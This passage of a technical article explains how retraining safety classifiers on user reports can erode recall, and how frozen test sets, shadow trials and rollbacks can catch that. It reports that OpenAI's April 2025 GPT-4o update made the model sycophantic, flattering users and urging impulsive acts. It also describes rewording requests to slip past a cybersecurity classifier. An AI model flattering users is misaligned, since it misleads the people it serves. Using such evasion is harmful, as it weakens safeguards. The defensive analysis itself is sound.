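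Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation partly because it makes the loop hard to poison. Anyone can create a group by sending 30 strange messages, but a person still has to accept it as a real threat. The confirmation step also limits what the system can learn, because only new attacks and new kinds of harm start a round. A round can fix wrong blocks on the same subject, but a wrong block alone doesn't start one. The student's question about painkillers is neither an attack nor a new kind of harm, so the company would still need her report to learn about the mistake.

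## Testing each new version and detecting drift

Repeated retraining on user reports can make a classifier worse even if reviewers label every report correctly and nobody tries to manipulate it. Complaints may fall with each new version while unreported harms slowly increase, so a developer needs tests that don't depend on complaints.

### Drift without an attacker

Part of the cause is that nearly all accepted reports are about wrong blocks, so each round of training contains far more examples that loosen the classifier than examples that tighten it.

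Users also change what they write. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, advises developers to avoid words that trigger the tool's cybersecurity classifier, for instance by writing "credential-leak" instead of "token exfiltration". A developer who takes this advice gets an answer and has no reason to report the mistake, so it goes uncorrected. If many honest users switch to milder wording, the next version may learn that such wording is nearly always acceptable, which would also help attackers who use it.

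Other users leave the service. Suppose that 500 of its 4,995 daily wrong flags affect biologists, and that these biologists move to a competitor. Wrong flags then fall by about 10% although the classifier hasn't changed. The developer also stops getting the reports it could have used to correct the classifier's mistakes in biology.

Reviewers and automatic labellers can repeat the old classifier's judgments. Accepted reports make up a tiny part of the training data, so a developer may fill the rest with ordinary traffic labelled by the current version. One day of the invented service's traffic would then contain 4,995 acceptable requests labelled "harmful". Reports would correct fewer than 100 of them, leaving about 50 wrong labels for every correction. Human reviewers can have a similar effect if they learned the policy mainly from the classifier's past decisions.

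User reports tend to make the classifier more lenient, copied labels preserve its old mistakes, and some mistakes go unreported because the affected users leave. The combined effect of these influences is hard to predict, so the developer has to measure it.

### Why a stable classifier can still be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they are later judged on. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. The theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, as users do when they reword a blocked request.

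Write D(θ) for the data that appear when model θ is in use. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means finding the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. If this process settles down, it reaches a performatively stable model:

stable model S = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(S)

Retraining S on the data it produces gives S again. The best model is defined differently, because each candidate has to face the data that it would itself produce:

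best model B = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

A simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. In it, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees 70% heads and changes the forecast to 70%. The chance of heads then rises to 74%, so the forecaster changes the forecast again. The forecasts eventually settle at 75%, because at that forecast the coin does land heads 75% of the time.

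That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.1875, and a forecast of 83% would lower it to 0.1833. The coin would then land heads only 77% of the time, but it would be easier to predict because its odds would be further from even. Retraining never produces this forecast, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the next forecast will change them.

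The gap in this example is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions, retraining approaches a stable model that is close to the best one. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models lead to the model with the highest possible loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the work on stable models to neural networks, which is closer to how guard models work.

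Even so, the guarantees don't apply to training on user reports. The theory assumes that the developer trains on data drawn from everything that happens under the current model, and reports cover only a small, self-selected part of it. In the extreme case where the invented service trained only on complaints about blocks, a classifier that flagged nothing would be stable, because nobody would complain about a block and there would be nothing to retrain on. All 1,000 harmful requests would get through every day.

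### Five rounds at the invented service

A less extreme version of this could easily happen. Suppose the invented service retrains its classifier five times, and each round cuts the false-positive rate by 20% and recall by one percentage point. Wrongly blocked users still complain 2% of the time and rightly blocked users 5% of the time.

| Retraining round | Wrong flags a day | Missed harms a day | Reports about blocks a day | Wrong flags avoided for each extra miss in that round |
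|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,995 | 50 | 148 | |
| 1 | 3,996 | 60 | 127 | 100 |
| 2 | 3,197 | 70 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 2,557 | 80 | 97 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,046 | 90 | 86 | 51 |
| 5 | 1,637 | 100 | 78 | 41 |

The number of harmful requests that get through doubles, even though the usual measures all improve. Reports fall by almost half, precision rises from 16% to 35%, and total mistakes drop from 5,045 a day to 1,737.

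Over the five rounds, the service avoids 3,358 wrong flags a day and misses 50 more harms. The trade is worthwhile only if one missed harm does less damage than about 67 wrong flags, which is far more likely for profanity than for biological weapons.

The trade also gets worse with each round, which the total doesn't show. Suppose the developer decides that one miss is as bad as 60 wrong flags. The five rounds together then look worthwhile, but the fourth and fifth each did more harm than good, and the developer would have done better to stop after the third.

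Report counts can't reveal any of this. If users report one in 50 missed harms, such reports would rise from one a day to two over all five rounds. After the first round, a month's total would rise from about 30 to 36, but chance alone moves a count of that size by five or six.

Retraining in smaller steps isn't enough to prevent this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a form of retraining that penalises large changes between versions. That may help when a classifier swings back and forth, but recall at the invented service never falls by more than one point at a time.

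### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented case of feedback pulling a model in the wrong direction involved GPT-4o, the chat model behind ChatGPT at the time, rather than a safety classifier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its chat models with several reward signals, which are scores used in training to rate a model's answers. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

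The updated model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

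OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern, and it decided to trust the positive results.

Its A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so part of the test relied on the same signal as the training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well on that part. A developer who retrains a classifier on complaints and then judges it by the number of complaints makes the same mistake.

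OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block a release if testers judge it unfit, even when A/B results look good.

The GPT-4o case is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. A click on a chat answer records a user's preference, while an accepted report has a label that somebody checked against a written policy. That check removes much of the bias towards pleasing users, but it doesn't change which mistakes users report. A sycophantic model is also easier to notice than a lenient classifier. Thousands of people could see GPT-4o's flattery within two days, but a user who gets harmful help from a chatbot usually doesn't report it.

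### A test set that reports cannot alter

The first safeguard is a frozen test set. The developer draws it from audit samples and other reviewed examples, and doesn't add, remove or relabel anything in it because of user reports.

Adding accepted reports to the test set makes almost any new version look better than the current one, even though reviewers have checked them. This is because the current version got every one of those reports wrong. Suppose the test set has 10,000 acceptable requests, of which the current classifier flags 50, or 0.5%. If the developer adds a month's 2,950 accepted reports, the current classifier's measured false-positive rate rises to 23%. A new version that fixed only half of the reported mistakes would have a measured rate of 12%, even if it flagged as much ordinary traffic as before. The developer should keep accepted reports that weren't used in training in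 a separate collection, which shows only whether the new version fixed the kinds of mistakes people complained about.

The test set's harmful examples should include some that the current classifier misses. If they all came from requests it had flagged, its measured recall would be 100%, as with a test set made of user reports, and no new version could do better. A set of 2,200 harmful requests that matched real traffic would include about 110 that the current version misses. The service's targeted audit finds about 20 misses a day, so collecting 110 would take about six days. Most would have scores just below the threshold, and the developer should weight them as in the audit so that they don't also represent misses with low scores.

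Pal and colleagues describe how Uber tests its guardrail on three sets of examples: a "golden" set of clear-cut cases, an adversarial set of jailbreaks and difficult borderline requests, and a production set sampled from live traffic. A new version has to pass on all three, so a gain on everyday requests can't make up for a loss on attacks. Uber also keeps related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the examples used to make changes or in those used to test them. Otherwise, the system could learn from one version of an attack and get credit for recognising another.

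A frozen test set becomes outdated as new subjects and attacks appear and as policy changes alter the right answers. After Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules, for example, some requests that the old policy covered became acceptable. When the policy changes, the developer should relabel the affected examples, give the set a new version number, and run both the old and the new classifier on it. Comparing the new classifier's score on this year's set with the old classifier's score on last year's would confuse the effect of changing the classifier with the effect of changing the set.

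A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 candidate classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score, part of its lead will be luck. The developer can guard against this by setting aside some of the examples and testing only the final candidate on them.

### Results by category and language

Overall recall can barely change even when a classifier starts failing badly on one part of the traffic. Suppose 4% of the harmful test examples are in Vietnamese, and retraining on mostly English reports cuts recall on them from 95% to 55%. Overall recall falls by only 1.6 points, but in a set of 2,200 harmful examples, the classifier would catch 48 of the 88 Vietnamese ones instead of 84. Reporting Vietnamese results in a separate row would make this drop obvious.

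The developer should report recall and the false-positive rate for each kind of harm and each language. Users who write in less common languages file fewer reports, so the test set may be the only way to detect worse performance in those languages.

Splitting the results makes each number less certain. With eight categories and five languages, 2,200 examples leave 55 for each combination. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 85% in one combination, the developer would need about 140 examples per version. Testing all 40 combinations at the usual 5% significance level would also produce two false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed. A fall in a small group is a good reason to collect more examples of that kind before deciding anything. The most dangerous categories should have enough examples from the start, even if they make up a tiny share of real traffic.

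### How many examples a comparison needs

Whether a test can detect a loss of recall depends mainly on how many harmful examples it contains. If the developer tests the old and new versions on separate random samples, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when recall hasn't changed, counting apparent changes in either direction. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 93%:

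n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

Each version therefore needs about 2,200 harmful examples. Detecting a one-point fall in recall, from 95% to 94%, would take over 8,000. With only 2,200, the test would detect such a fall about three times in ten. The invented service could therefore test every version, find no significant loss each time, and still lose five points of recall in five rounds.

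Testing both versions on the same examples usually needs far fewer. Most harmful requests are easy enough for both versions to catch, and a few are hard enough for both to miss. These tell the developer nothing about which version is better. Only the disagreements matter. Write b for the share of harmful examples that only the old version catches and c for the share that only the new one catches. The number of examples needed is then approximately:

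n = 7.84 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 3% of the examples are caught only by the old version and 1% only by the new one, recall has fallen by two points, and about 780 examples are enough to detect the drop. Fewer examples are needed because the two versions make similar mistakes. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, the developer would again need about 2,200 examples, though the same set could test both versions. A retrained classifier normally shares most of its predecessor's mistakes, so testing both versions on the same examples is nearly always worthwhile.

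False positives are harder to measure this way because they are rare. To detect a fall in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.4% with separate samples, the developer would need to review about 70,000 acceptable requests for each version. Live traffic is a much better source of data on false positives.

### A limit on lost recall

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how much recall it is prepared to lose. Otherwise, once a new version has cut complaints by a third, people will find reasons to accept whatever loss of recall comes with it. Pal and colleagues report that Uber sets its thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed in advance.

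Sometimes a loss in performance is worth accepting. OpenAI says it knowingly accepted "modestly reduced recall" in a tool that reviews programmers' code, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The tool is not a safety classifier, so a miss doesn't risk giving someone help with a weapon. But OpenAI made the decision explicitly, which is better than discovering the loss several versions later.

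The limit should apply to the largest plausible loss, not just the measured one. Suppose the limit is 1.5 percentage points and the developer tests both versions on the same 2,200 harmful examples. The old version catches 66 examples that the new one misses, and the new version catches 44 that the old one misses, so the measured loss is one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The new version fails because the true loss could plausibly exceed 1.5 points. The developer can collect more examples to narrow the interval, or train another version.

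The choice of which version to compare with also matters. At the invented service, all five rounds pass if each version may lose up to 1.5 points against the one before it, but the second round already fails if every version has to stay within 1.5 points of the original. The developer should therefore keep the original classifier as a fixed reference, replace it only when someone deliberately decides to accept a different level of recall, and write down the reason.

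Different harms need different limits on how much detection can drop. A developer might accept a two-point drop for profanity in return for far fewer wrong flags, but no drop for biological weapons. No test can prove that a drop is exactly zero, so for biological weapons the developer has to set a very small limit, test on many examples, and have a person read every harmful request that the old version caught and the new one misses.

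### A silent trial on live traffic

A version that passes its test on the frozen set can then run alongside the current one. Both score the same live requests, but only the current version's decisions affect users. Uber calls this shadow mode and uses it for every new set of rules.

The silent trial quickly shows how often the new version would flag requests, but not how often it would be wrong. Pal and colleagues likewise treat disagreements with the active version as cases to investigate, not necessarily as mistakes by the new one. Uber has a stronger model judge live examples without access to the guardrail's decision. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both the judge and the guardrail can be wrong about the same case.

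For comparing two versions, reviewers can concentrate on the disagreements. Take the first round at the invented service, with these illustrative numbers for one day:

| Who flags the request | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version | 20 | 1,489 | 1,509 |
| Only the new version | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The new version wrongly flags 999 fewer requests and catches ten fewer harmful ones. Reviewers can work this out from the 2,009 disputed requests, without searching nearly a million others for harms that both versions missed. Reading them takes about a fifth as long as the service's daily audit of 10,000 requests would. One day isn't quite enough, because the difference of ten varies by about five or six by chance. Over a week, the loss comes to about 70, with a chance variation of about 14, so it is clearly more than noise. The silent trial can therefore detect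 a one-point loss of recall that a frozen set of 2,200 examples might well miss.

A silent trial can't test a new output guard on requests that the old input guard blocks, because the chat model never answers them. Reviewers also can't read requests from customers with zero-retention agreements. Above all, the trial can't show how people react to the new version, because they never encounter it.

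### Gradual release and rollback

The service can see how users react to a new version only once that version starts making decisions. A gradual release might start with 1% of accounts, then expand to 10%, and finally to everyone. The service should assign each account, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise, a user who resends a blocked question might get an answer, and an attacker could keep trying until a request reached the more lenient version.

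The developer shouldn't expect to learn much from user reports at this stage. At the invented service, 1% of traffic would include about 40 wrong flags a day but produce only one or two reports. A sudden rise in reports would be a clear warning, but a lack of them would be very weak evidence that the new version works well. The early stages are more useful for finding technical faults and for seeing whether blocked users reword their requests, accept the fallback model's answer or close the app.

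The developer also needs a quick way to restore the previous version. This may require restoring the old model's threshold and any added rules along with the model itself. Uber saves each agent's complete set of rules as a snapshot and uses the same snapshot in the silent trial and the limited release. It can return to an earlier snapshot by changing a configuration file, without changing the software that runs the model.

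It's better to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback and who can order it. For example, the invented service could roll back at once if reviewers confirm that the new version allows a kind of weapons request the old one blocked. If complaints about recipes rise, it could investigate before deciding. A rollback also brings back the old version's mistakes, so the pharmacy student's question would be blocked again. To limit this, the developer could add a temporary rule for questions like hers while it trains a better version.

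### What to watch after release

Some problems appear only after weeks of use. The table lists warning signs and what the developer can do about each.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fall, but the audit finds as many wrong blocks as before | Users have given up on reporting | Track reports per wrong block, not just total reports |
| Flags in one subject drop sharply | The classifier has become lenient there, or the people who ask about it have left | Run the reference version on the same requests and count active users in that subject |
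| More users send a reworded request straight after a block | Honest users are getting round a mistake, or someone is probing the classifier | Review a sample of the original and reworded requests together |
| More requests score just below the threshold | Traffic has changed, or the new version scores differently | Audit that range and reset the threshold if necessary |
| Reviewers agree with the classifier more often | The classifier has improved, or reviewers have started to copy it | Give them settled cases that the classifier gets wrong |
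| The audit's estimate of missed harms rises | Recall has fallen, or users are sending more harmful requests | Compare recall on the frozen set with the original version's |

The last sign is the most important and the slowest to appear. The invented service's estimate of daily misses varies by about eight when it pools 30 days of audits, so the difference between two months varies by about 12. A rise from 50 misses to 60 after one round would be indistinguishable from that variation. The rise to 100 after five rounds would be obvious if the developer compared the latest month with the first, but it could go unnoticed if the developer compared each month only with the one before.

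When the flag rate changes, the developer needs to know whether the classifier or the traffic caused it. The developer can find out by running the reference version on a sample of current requests. If the reference version flags 0.6% of traffic in January and 0.4% in June, the requests have changed, because that classifier has not. If the reference and retrained versions flag very different shares of the same June traffic, retraining has changed the classifier.

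This still doesn't show why the traffic changed. Biologists may have left because of the classifier's mistakes, or because the university term ended. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with recognising changes caused by a model's own predictions. A service with enough users could also run an experiment, keeping a random 5% of accounts on the older version for a few months, except for the most dangerous kinds of harm, where everyone should have the stronger protection. The end of term would affect both groups equally. If biologists leave only the group with the newer version, that version is driving them away, and the developer should look for its mistakes in biology even though users are no longer reporting them.
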